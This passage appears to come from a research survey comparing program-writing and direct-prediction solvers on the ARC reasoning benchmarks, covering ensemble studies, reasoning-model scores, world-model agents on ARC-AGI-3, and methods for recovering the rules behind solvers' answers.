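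A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence, whereas a loop in a program can run as often as necessary. The limit is less strict for a language model that writes a grid cell by cell, because it runs all its layers again for each cell. It is less strict still for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

Ingram and Merritt trained a small transformer, with 1.7 million parameters, on each of 302 ARC tasks. On 210 of them, it got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the grids. They conclude that the network learned local patterns but could not combine them into a correct whole. The results are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it. Small independent errors add up over a grid, as in the earlier 100-cell example. At 97% accuracy per cell, only 5% of such grids would be entirely right. When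 the output resembles the input, copying the input may also get 80% of the cells right.

Ingram and Merritt's analysis of ViTARC, an independent project, is more informative. ViTARC trained a separate network for each of 400 ARC tasks, with up to a million examples per task. The average solve rate was 77.7% on the types of task they expected to suit a transformer, but 51.9% on tasks that need repeated steps or a search through combinations. The network trained on one task about packing shapes into a space never solved it. Training on many examples therefore doesn't remove every weakness in this kind of network, although 51.9% is far from complete failure.

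Direct solvers are also inconsistent from one input to the next. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their tasks ten test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B answered 63.48% of the test inputs correctly, but every model answered all ten correctly on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If the models either applied a task's rule perfectly or failed on every input, the two percentages would be about the same. The models may have found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it, or they may have used an unintended rule that works on some inputs. A correct program would have solved all ten, although a false-positive program could also solve some and fail others.

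The researchers also found that the models' internal representations of tasks formed groups by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the detailed rules were quite different. This suggests that a model can identify the kind of operation a task requires and still fail to carry it out exactly.

Exact execution should matter more as rules get longer, but the evidence is mixed. According to Vahdati and colleagues, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two reasoning steps, so an advantage on long chains has little room to show. ARC-AGI-2 has longer chains, yet program solvers' scores fell by about as much as those of other solvers. A program solver still has to work out every step from the examples, and exact execution doesn't help with that. ARC-AGI-2 is also not a neutral test, because it was designed to resist brute-force search.

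### Rules that are hard to code

Code can capture even the concepts that favour direct prediction, at least as they appear in ConceptARC. The task generator built by Mondorf and colleagues can express every original ConceptARC task as a program. When they ran these programs on the original input grids, they obtained the outputs that the designers had made by hand. Some rules may still be difficult to express as a program. The example of the bar with a tail suggests why, and Li and colleagues describe the direct solver as applying concepts flexibly, without depending on symbols.

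The programming language was designed with the 16 concepts in mind and has operations for selecting objects by position, containment and other properties. A program solver has to find suitable code from a few pairs of grids. If the code for a visual rule is long, or depends on a measure that programmers rarely use, the network will seldom produce it. In that case, a correct program exists, but the solver's search does not find it.

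The experiment with random seeds cannot separate these two possibilities. Suppose that only one sample in 100,000 is a correct program for some task. A solver has a 2% chance of finding one with 2,048 samples and an 18% chance with 20,000. With 2,048 samples, the solver would miss the task on nearly every seed, so the task would look unsuited to programs. A useful test would be to run a much larger program search on the tasks that only the direct solver solved. If the search solved most of them, the split would be due more to a lack of samples than to the nature of the rules.

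Li and colleagues give conflicting views on whether smarter program search would help. They expect a large benefit from it when they discuss their search budget, but in their concluding discussion they consider it unlikely to be fruitful. They say the same of training direct solvers on more data. They would prefer a programming language whose basic operations are trained networks, so that one program could combine exact steps with visual judgements.

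### Why the two should agree in theory

Li and colleagues find the split surprising because fitting a function and predicting from examples are often two ways of doing the same calculation. Suppose that a learner sees the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and assumes that the output is w times the input. The standard least-squares formula gives

w = (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2²) = 2

so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The learner can get the same answer without calculating w, by adding up the known outputs with weights that compare each known input with the new one:

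(3×1/5) × 2 + (3×2/5) × 4 = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6

The first calculation finds a function and the second works directly from the examples, but both give the same output for every input. The kernel trick extends this equivalence to much more complicated functions.

The two networks should also agree if they learn perfectly from the same unlimited supply of problems. A vote over enough sampled programs would then give each answer the same probability as the direct network does by averaging over rules, so both would choose the same answer. Any difference between real solvers must therefore come from imperfect learning or too few samples.

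Li and colleagues expect convergence because transformers can approximate any function. But this only guarantees that some large enough network could solve the tasks, not that a network with 8 billion parameters will learn to solve them from 100,000 problems, or even 400,000. A network that writes programs only has to learn when to count, because the interpreter does the counting. A network that predicts outputs directly also has to learn how to count, and may need far more data or more parameters to do it reliably. Visual judgements may be easier for the direct network, because it doesn't have to find a formula for what it detects.

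Finite training and exact execution are therefore closely connected, because the kind of output determines which parts of a task the network has to learn, and limited training determines which of those parts it learns badly. The limits on the correlation stayed nearly constant as the training set grew from 100,000 to 400,000 problems, so there is no sign that the solvers were converging. That is a small range, though, and larger networks could behave differently.

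### Spreadsheets and differences within each kind

The split did not appear on the spreadsheet problems in *RobustFill*, where writing programs was the stronger method. Li and colleagues point out that ARC involves a richer range of functions. A spreadsheet rule such as the one that turns "January" into "jan" is already a short program and requires no judgement about shapes. If direct solvers succeed because the rules are awkward to code, they should lose their advantage on problems like these. The two studies used different networks and training data, which may also help explain their different results.

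Cole and his collaborators reached the opposite conclusion on ARC, favouring direct prediction with test-time training. So the two kinds of solver would probably complement each other less in a field where either every rule or no rule is easy to code.

Scores also vary widely within each kind. Among the program solvers already described, Joffe and Eliasmith's scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and Pang's scored 77.1%. Among the direct solvers, CompressARC scored 20% and the combined VARC networks scored 60.4%. These systems differ in their underlying models, training data, budgets and test sets, and those differences can easily affect scores more than the choice between writing a program and writing a grid. Knowing that a system writes programs therefore doesn't help much in predicting how many tasks it will solve. It is more useful for guessing which tasks the system will solve compared with a direct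 solver of similar strength.

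## Whether the difference lasts in stronger systems

Li and colleagues found the split between program solvers and direct solvers in 8-billion-parameter networks that could each produce only one kind of output. The strongest solvers now use reasoning models, language models that write a long chain of text before they answer. On an ARC task, a reasoning model may propose a rule in words, test it on a demonstration pair, find a mistake, propose another rule and then write the output grid. If it has a Python interpreter, it may also write and run code as it reasons.

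### Why reasoning models fit neither category

On the three-number problem, a reasoning model might write: "The middle number fits both pairs. So does the largest number, which seems more natural. The answer for (8, 2, 5) is 8." The network produced the 8 without running a function, so it is a direct solver. But the text also states two rules and checks them against the demonstration pairs, as a program solver would.

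As with Berman's English instructions, this check is less reliable than running a program. The final answer also might not follow from the rule in the text.

Chollet and colleagues interpret a chain of reasoning as a program written in natural language. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a setting that reasons for longer, wrote 138,000. Such a chain is a program only in a loose sense, because it works through one test input and nobody can run it on another.

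Access to an interpreter makes the two categories even harder to separate. A model that runs `max(x)` on the test input and copies the result is a program solver, but one that uses Python only to count cells and then writes the grid itself falls between the two. The same model can do either on different attempts at the same task, and its score does not show which it did.

### Current scores

The Decoder called ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The strength of the evidence for ARC-AGI-2 depends on who ran the test. ARC Prize tests systems on semi-private tasks, while developers usually report their own results on public ones, which may have leaked. The table includes a solver from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, by independent researcher Johan Land. The Gemini figure comes from Vahdati and colleagues, who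 took it from ARC Prize's leaderboard in February 2026.

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per task | Tasks | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 | semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Land's solver | 76.1% | $19.69 | public | developer |
| Imbue with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.1% | $8.71 | public | developer |
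| Confluence Labs | 97.9% | $11.77 | public | developer |
| NVARC | 24.03% | $0.20 | private | Kaggle competition |

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 in a test by ARC Prize, at a total cost of $26,000. The test used ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. In ARC Prize's test on the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long context, the model scored 99.9%.

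OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. How much an agent remembers can therefore affect its score far more than most design choices that researchers compare.

Developers have reached the maximum score on the 25 public games, which ARC-AGI-3's designers intended as an easier demonstration set. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) report a score of 100 with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They replayed the recorded games through ARC Prize's interface, so the scoring is official, but the games may have been in the models' training data.

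These figures will soon be out of date. In *AI #197*, thezvi names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, and PYMNTS reports on two other new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The 2026 ARC competition has separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The deadline for submissions is 2 November, and the results are due on 4 December. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page, ARC Prize offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100% with no internet access during the evaluation. Tufa Labs won an interim prize for open-source entries up to 30 June with "The Duck", which ARC Prize describes as a small language model that plays by writing and running code.

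### What near-saturation means for the 2024 findings

Two solvers can complement each other only on tasks that at least one of them fails. If they solve shares p and d of the tasks, the share that exactly one of them solves is at most

(1 − p) + (1 − d)

The two solvers in Li and colleagues' largest system differed on at least 32.5% of the tasks, meaning that one succeeded and the other failed. Two solvers that each score 95% can differ on at most 10% of tasks. Combining them can still remove some of the remaining failures, but it can raise the score by at most five percentage points.

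High scores also make it hard to tell whether the two kinds of solver have become more alike. Suppose each solves 114 of 120 tasks. If both fail the same six tasks, the correlation between their successes is 1. If they have no failures in common, it is about −0.05. The correlation therefore depends on a handful of tasks, some of which may be ambiguous or faulty.

The 2024 finding therefore still holds for the networks that Li and colleagues tested, but near-saturation makes it less useful as a guide to building the highest-scoring system. Near-saturation also overturns some broader claims from that time. Direct solvers then seemed to need test-time training to score well, but reasoning models now score above 80% on a harder benchmark without changing their weights. These models' reasoning may include the search and checking that program solvers do, so their success doesn't show that direct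 prediction alone is enough.

The split could also matter where computation is limited. Vahdati and colleagues compare the leading commercial model, which scored 84.6%, with the best system within the Kaggle limits, which scored 24%. According to Chollet and colleagues, the performance of reasoning models still depends on how well their training covered the kind of task. A high ARC score may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of rules.

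### Text, pictures and code in one solver

Land's solver gives some evidence on whether the split persists in reasoning models. It uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to generate up to 29 candidate answers for each test input. For eight candidates, the models read the grids as text, and for ten they read them as a picture. In both cases, they write the output grid directly. For the other eleven, they write Python, and usually run and revise it before answering. The solver stops early to save money if the first eight candidates it generates, a mix of text and code, largely agree.

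On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, 130 of the 167 test inputs had all 29 candidates. The table compares the groups on those 130 inputs and counts an input as solved if any candidate in the group was correct.

| Groups compared | Only the first solved it | Only the second solved it | Total differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and text | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Code and pictures | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| Text and pictures | 13 | 17 | 30 |

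The two groups that write grids directly differed from each other at least as often as either differed from the group that writes programs. In this solver, how a model receives the grids seems to matter about as much as whether it writes a program.

Land's published counts also allow a comparison between code and the two direct groups combined. At least one program and at least one directly written grid were correct on 88 inputs. Only programs succeeded on another seven, and only direct answers on another 13. The correlation between program success and direct success is about 0.59, well above the upper limits of 0.33 to 0.37 calculated for Li and colleagues' solvers. This is consistent with reasoning models using similar abilities for both kinds of output.

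The comparison is rough. Land counted a success if any of many candidates was correct, while Li and colleagues counted the answers each solver submitted. The groups also contain different numbers of candidates and different mixes of models. Land ran the solver once, so some of the differences are probably due to luck.

Some individual tasks still fit the old division. One requires finding a small region and magnifying it. Seven of the ten picture candidates solved it, compared with one of the eight text candidates and none of the eleven programs. Another requires tracing the edges of shapes, and only programs solved it. Land also found that slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones. He suspects exact pictures led the models to read the grid cell by cell instead of looking at shapes.

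The solver gives all the candidates and their reasoning to GPT-5.2 to judge. Three copies of the judge each pick a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one, and the two grids with the most points become the solver's answers. On one input, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave a different wrong grid, and one gave the correct grid. The judge identified that the groups differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid, and it included the correct grid among its choices.

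Selecting answers by judging their reasoning solved seven more inputs than a majority vote over the same candidates. The judge can also combine parts of several candidates into a new grid, which solved one more. It still missed 17 inputs that had a correct candidate. An earlier judge that scored each explanation for logical consistency worked less well, because an explanation can be logical and still rest on an unintended rule.

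### Using a direct prediction to choose a program

Ensembles like those from 2024 use either a program's answer or a direct prediction. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses direct predictions to choose between programs. The method starts with a set of candidate programs and several test inputs. A language model predicts the output for one test input, and the method eliminates every program that gives a different output. It repeats this with further inputs as needed.

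The method keeps the number of predictions small by picking the input that eliminates the most programs in the worst case. Suppose three programs fit the demonstration pairs of the three-number problem.

| Test input | Largest | Middle element | Largest odd | Programs eliminated, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9, 4) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (3, 8, 5) | 8 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| (8, 2, 5) | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

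The method would choose (8, 2, 5), because each of the three possible predictions leaves only one program. If the model predicts 8, "take the largest" remains, and executing it exactly gives the answers for the other inputs without further predictions from the model. But if the model wrongly predicts 2, the method eliminates the correct program and uses the wrong program for every later answer.

Lee and colleagues report significant improvements in accuracy and efficiency on four benchmarks, including 1D-ARC (the one-dimensional version of the puzzles) and a test in which programs model a small grid world. The method should help most when one rule applies to many inputs, as in a spreadsheet column. An ordinary ARC task often has only one test input, so the prediction used to select the program is already an answer to the task.

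Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane's solver uses a list of numbers to represent a program. One network produces the list from the demonstration pairs, and a second network applies it to an input grid. The solver searches for the rule by adjusting the numbers until the second network reproduces the demonstration outputs, then applies the final list to the test input. Land groups this work with solvers that combine learned representations and explicit search over programs.

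Like a program solver, this design keeps one description of the rule separate from the input and checks it on the demonstration pairs. But the description is a list of numbers that a person cannot read, and a network carries it out only approximately. Small changes to the numbers usually change the output gradually, which makes the search easier to guide than a search through Python programs, where replacing `max` with `min` changes the whole function.

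### The refinement loop

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". Chollet and colleagues define a refinement loop as repeatedly turning a program or model into a slightly better one using feedback, and argue that both kinds of solver rely on it. Evolutionary search refines code, while test-time training refines a network's weights, which then act as a program for the task. A reasoning model revises its text when it or a separate verifier model finds a mistake.

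This explains why both kinds of solver improve with more computation on a single task, and why both depend heavily on the demonstration pairs. But adjusting weights makes different rules easy to find than editing code does, so two solvers can receive the same feedback and still solve different tasks. The definition is also so broad that almost any method that learns by correcting errors fits it.

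The evidence on refinement is mixed. Chollet and colleagues report that Poetiq's refinement loop, which added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Land found that iterative refinement made the candidates less varied and lowered performance, so his solver generates them independently. The two results are compatible if refinement improves a nearly correct rule but makes a model less likely to abandon a wrong one. His solver still revises the code within each Python candidate, so his objection cannot apply to every kind of refinement.

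### Do agents need executable world models?

In ARC-AGI-3, the choice between programs and direct prediction takes a new form. Before acting, an agent can write an executable world model, a program that predicts what each action will do, and test a plan in it without using actions in the game. Or it can keep notes such as "the arrow moves the blue square until it hits a wall" and choose each action based on those notes and the current screen.

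Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool:

- The textual variant has to keep a written description of the game.
- The executable variant also has to maintain a program that models the game and code for planning, in any form it likes.
- The simplification variant receives additional prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
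- The verification variant adds a fixed structure for the program and tools that test it against everything recorded so far.

The main test runs every recorded attempt through the program. After each action, the program must predict whether the game continues and, if it does, all 4,096 cells of the next settled screen. The agent is responsible for running the test and fixing any mismatch. Passing shows only that the program fits past observations, so a program that passes can still be incorrect.

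Rodionov ran each variant with two models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and "xhigh". Each combination played each of the 25 public games once. Games were scored with ARC-AGI-3's official measure, which is based on the squared ratio of human to agent actions. According to Lehmann and colleagues, an agent that beats the human baseline can earn up to 115 points for a level, later levels count for more, and the score for a game is capped at 100.

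The table gives each variant's average score, with its token use in brackets. Token use is in millions of output tokens, with other tokens converted according to their relative price.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
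| gpt-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

The choice of model and effort level affected the score most. The average score across the four variants rose from 34.36 with the weakest combination to 72.52 with the strongest. Within each combination, the best and worst variants differed by only 5 to 14.5 points.

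Requiring a program didn't reliably help. With gpt-5.5, the textual variant beat the executable one at both levels of effort, by 7.69 and 2.81 points. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the program diverted effort from playing the game. Prompts to simplify the program raised the score in three of the four settings but lowered it in the weakest, perhaps because reorganising a program hurts before the agent has a stable idea of the game.

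The verification variant came first in every setting, although its lead over the simplification variant was only 0.62 points in one of them. It used between 1.8 and 3.3 times as many weighted tokens as the textual variant. It also received templates and planning tools that the others lacked, so its advantage may not come from replaying past actions alone. Rodionov did not test verification without simplification.

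The textual variant could also write short Python programs whenever it needed them. The experiment therefore tests the effect of requiring the agent to maintain a program throughout the game. It can't show how an agent would do without any code.

In a follow-up, Rodionov ran the textual and verification variants with a stronger model, gpt-5.6-sol. Both used an updated version of the agent, so their results can be compared with each other but not directly with the earlier ones. The human baseline for all 183 levels is 17,135 actions.

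| Effort and variant | Score | Unsolved levels | Actions | Weighted tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh, textual | 92.34 | 5 | not reported | 32.32 |
| xhigh, verification | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| max, textual | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| max, verification | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At maximum effort, the textual variant finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong enough model can therefore complete these games without maintaining or verifying a program. Verification still made play more efficient, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

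Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agents and blocked web searches. This reduces the risk of memorised solutions but doesn't remove it, because gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol came out after the games became public and could still recognise a game from its screens.

### Making the model optional

The Tycho system by Lehmann and colleagues lets the agent decide whether a program is worth writing. They liken acting directly from the screen and the recorded history to transduction, and writing an executable world model to induction. The agent's programs can track things the screen doesn't show, such as a counter or the position of a scrolling camera, so they can make different predictions from two identical screens.

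They tested four policies with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 25 public games, playing each game once per policy. In the table, prediction accuracy is the share of tested actions for which the program available before the action correctly predicted the next screen, ignoring any cells the program left blank.

| Policy | Score | Levels completed | Prediction accuracy | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
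| No world model | 79.07 | 157 | not applicable | $5,660 |
| The player may write one | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,270 |
| The player may ask a separate builder for one | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | $5,780 |
| The builder repairs it automatically after errors | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | $8,030 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but scored lowest of the three policies that used them. This may be partly because it made so many model calls. It called the builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 when the player chose when to ask, and five of its games ended because they reached the limit on model calls.

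Accurate predictions also don't reveal the aim of a game. In one game, the builder wrote a program that reproduced every observed move, but nobody had yet seen a level completed. The agent guessed the goal from pictures on the screen, made long plans to reach several possible goals, and took 314 actions without completing a level.

Another game shows how a program can expose a wrong idea. In the agent's program, every piston extended downwards, and a search through all 6,888 reachable states found no way to win. This led the agent to consider that pistons might extend away from whatever surface held them. The first move of its new plan also tested part of this idea, and the agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

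The two studies tested different ways of checking a program against past observations, and their results differed. Rodionov's agent ran the checks itself, and this verification variant always came first. Tycho called the builder whenever a check failed, whether or not the error affected the next decision, and this automatic repair did worse than the two optional policies. The studies also used different models and tools, so they do not isolate the effect of checking.

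The game-by-game results are still consistent with the old split. Compared with using no world model, Tycho's automatic repair scored higher on eight games, lower on eight and the same on nine. It completed all eight levels of the game in which the agent with the optional builder had guessed the goal wrongly. These differences may reflect lasting strengths and weaknesses of each approach or just luck. In Rodionov's study, the verification variant scored 4.76 on one game with gpt-5.5 at xhigh effort, but at least 47 on the same game in each of the three weaker settings. Playing every game many times under each policy would distinguish the two explanations, as Li and colleagues did for their solvers by training many copies with different random seeds.

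## Recovering a rule from a solver that answers directly

A program solver produces its answer by running a program that expresses the rule, while a direct solver returns only a grid. If people could recover the rule from a direct solver afterwards, writing programs would lose part of its claimed advantage. Researchers have tried to recover it by asking the model to state its rule, searching for a program that reproduces its answer, and examining the parameters that test-time training adjusts.

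A recovered rule can match a solver's answer even if the solver didn't use that rule. Suppose a direct solver receives (3, 8, 5) in the three-number problem and answers 8. "Take the largest" fits that answer, even if the network chose 8 because it was the second number.

### Asking the model for its rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether models solve ConceptARC tasks using the concepts the designers intended. They tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 tasks, counting each test input as a task. The models had to give both a rule in English and the output grid, with one attempt per task. In some runs they received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and in others as images.

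The researchers then classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect, where an incorrect rule fails on the demonstration pairs. One person classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. When four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, each pair of people agreed on an average of 84.8% of the rules, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

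The table covers answers with the correct grid. The models received text, had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python. The human rules come from unpublished data that Moskvichev and colleagues collected for the original ConceptARC study.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
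| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Without access to Python, o3's share was about 32%, so Python does not explain the result.

In one task, the intended rule is to return the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In the row blue, yellow, orange, which the text encodes as 1, 4, 7, each colour occurs once, so both rules return yellow. If the order is yellow, blue, orange, or 4, 1, 7, the intended rule returns blue, but Claude's still returns yellow. Claude's rule happened to give the correct grid on the actual test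 input.

People saw coloured images, so they could not have used the digits that encode the colours. To test how much models depend on these digits, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "&" and ran a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Its scores in two runs fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. The researchers suspect the model has overfitted to the usual digits. The drop shows that the encoding matters, but a model may also find rows of punctuation harder to read, whatever rule it uses.

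Other unintended rules would still work if the symbols were changed. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it. A covered shape has fewer visible cells, so the rule fits the demonstration pairs, and it would also have worked on the task's other test inputs. Adding a few test inputs may therefore not expose an unintended rule. Unintended rules were especially common for horizontal and vertical shapes, a concept that suited Li and colleagues' direct solver. When tasks on this concept were given as text, 45% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstration pairs were unintended.

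The kind of rule a model states helps predict whether its answer is right. The published percentages imply that o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and about 55% when it stated an unintended one. An unintended rule that fails on the test input is the English equivalent of a false-positive program.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table, because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. Under the extreme assumption that all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. Moskvichev's team also collected no rules for wrong answers, and nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would take shortcuts too.

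When the models received images, their rules were often better than their grids.

| Model, given images | Stated the intended rule | Produced the correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

In about half the cases where o3 stated the intended rule, it produced a wrong grid. The models often got the grid's size wrong or put an object slightly out of place. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for such an answer, even though someone else might be able to apply the stated rule correctly. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in 2023. It could turn people's descriptions into working programs far more often than it could draw the correct grid by following the descriptions itself.

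### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

Beger and colleagues also checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, even if the grid was incorrect. The rule did so for 98.1% of o3's text answers, and for more than 90% of answers in every combination of model and format they examined. These figures exclude answers with an unclear rule or an invalid grid. They conclude that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

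This high agreement shows that the models don't usually write a plausible rule unrelated to their answer, but they could still find the answer some other way and then compose a rule to match. Although the requested format puts the rule before the grid, both follow a long stretch of reasoning that may already have produced the grid.

Stated rules also vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test inputs, with text and without Python. The overall share of each kind of rule hardly changed, but o3's rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% of the inputs, although its answers were consistently right or consistently wrong on 81%. Some of that variation could come from the people classifying the rules. Even so, a stated rule is best read as an account of one attempt, since the same model may give a different kind of rule for the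 same task on another attempt.

### Searching for a program that gives the same answer

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) recover a rule from a wrong answer by searching for a program that would have produced it. The method needs only the answer, so it works on people as well as on models whose internals are secret.

The search begins with a reference program, which implements the intended rule in a domain-specific language with 160 functions. A language model receives this program, the task and the wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines that might make the program produce that answer. It makes 15 proposals per answer, five each with a limit of two, four and eight changed lines. The researchers apply each set of changes, delete any lines that no longer affect the output, and run the resulting program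 on the test input. They keep a program if its output matches the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten or more cells.

On the three-number problem, the reference program would be `max(x)`. If a solver answered 2 to (8, 2, 5), changing `max` to `min` would reproduce the answer, and so would replacing the whole expression with `x[1]`, so the search would keep both. Only `x[1]` fits the demonstration pairs, but the filter compares programs only with the solver's answer, so that it can keep a rule that contradicts some of the pairs.

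The human answers come from more than 1,700 people who attempted the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. After the researchers removed blank grids, copies of grids shown in the task, and near-misses that were probably slips of the mouse, 7,402 wrong attempts remained. The guided search reproduced 49.1% of them. For comparison, the researchers tried every valid single-line change to the reference programs for the 400 training tasks, more than 16 million changes. These reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts on those tasks, about half as many as the guided search.

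They then applied the method to two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which answered each training task ten times. GPT-OSS-120B ran at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, the figures for people also cover the training tasks, and the last two columns give shares of the errors that the search reproduced.

| Source of the errors | Accuracy | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening, in points | Fits some demonstration pairs | Fits all of them |
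|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 | 22.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 33.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 14.7% | 1.1% |

The recovered programs were usually shorter than the reference programs. The method favours short programs because it can replace or delete lines but never lengthen the program. To correct for this, LeGris and colleagues ran the same search on correct answers. On the training tasks, programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter than the reference, and programs for correct answers were 5.2% shorter. The table reports the difference, 13.9 percentage points, as extra shortening. This extra shortening was largest for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, which suggests that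 a model uses simpler rules when it has less time to reason.

One task requires colouring every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. People's most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead. That rule fits the first two demonstration pairs but fails on the third. Mistakes of this kind, where the solver applies the right operation but bases it on the wrong feature, made up about 45% of the human errors that the search reproduced. They were also the most common kind for both models.

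On the training tasks, when the program recovered from a human error fitted only some of the demonstration pairs, it fitted the first pair or first few in 41% of cases and only the last pair or last few in 17%. People may be forming a rule from the first pairs and not checking it carefully against the rest. But the researchers point out that task designers may simply tend to put the easier pairs first. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed a similar preference on the tasks used to compare people and models.

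People and models also failed on largely different tasks. The rank correlation between their success rates on individual tasks was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. The programs for their errors differed slightly too, as machine errors more often involved added arithmetic and human errors more often left out a single step of drawing or recolouring.

### Why a matching program may be the wrong one

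More than three quarters of the human errors that the search reproduced correspond to programs that fit none of the demonstration pairs. Few people would knowingly adopt a rule that contradicts every example. Some may have understood the intended rule but left the drawing unfinished, and a program can produce the same output by omitting a step. In other cases, the program may match the answer by coincidence. LeGris and colleagues see the programs as evidence that people accept rules that are good enough, but that explanation is much more plausible for the fifth or so that fit some of the pairs than for the rest.

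Several programs can explain the same mistake, and the search found a median of two for each human error. To measure how often it finds the right one, the researchers created 148 errors by altering reference programs. When allowed to change up to three lines, the search found a program that reproduced the wrong answer in 147 of the 148 cases, but it recovered the exact altered program in only about two thirds. A matching program is therefore much easier to find than the one that produced the answer, even when that program is known to exist and be close to the reference.

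The search could also miss many unintended rules. Only 7.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's reproduced errors matched a program that fitted every demonstration pair. Yet in the study by Beger and colleagues, 52% of o3's wrong text answers came with an unintended rule, which by definition fits every pair. The gap may partly reflect differences in models and tasks, but the search may also contribute to it, because it tries only programs close to the intended rule and cannot add lines. One of o3's rules for isolating a repeated pattern had five steps, including dropping the background cells from each row and then finding the shortest repeating unit of what remained. Small changes to a short program for the intended rule are unlikely to produce this rule.

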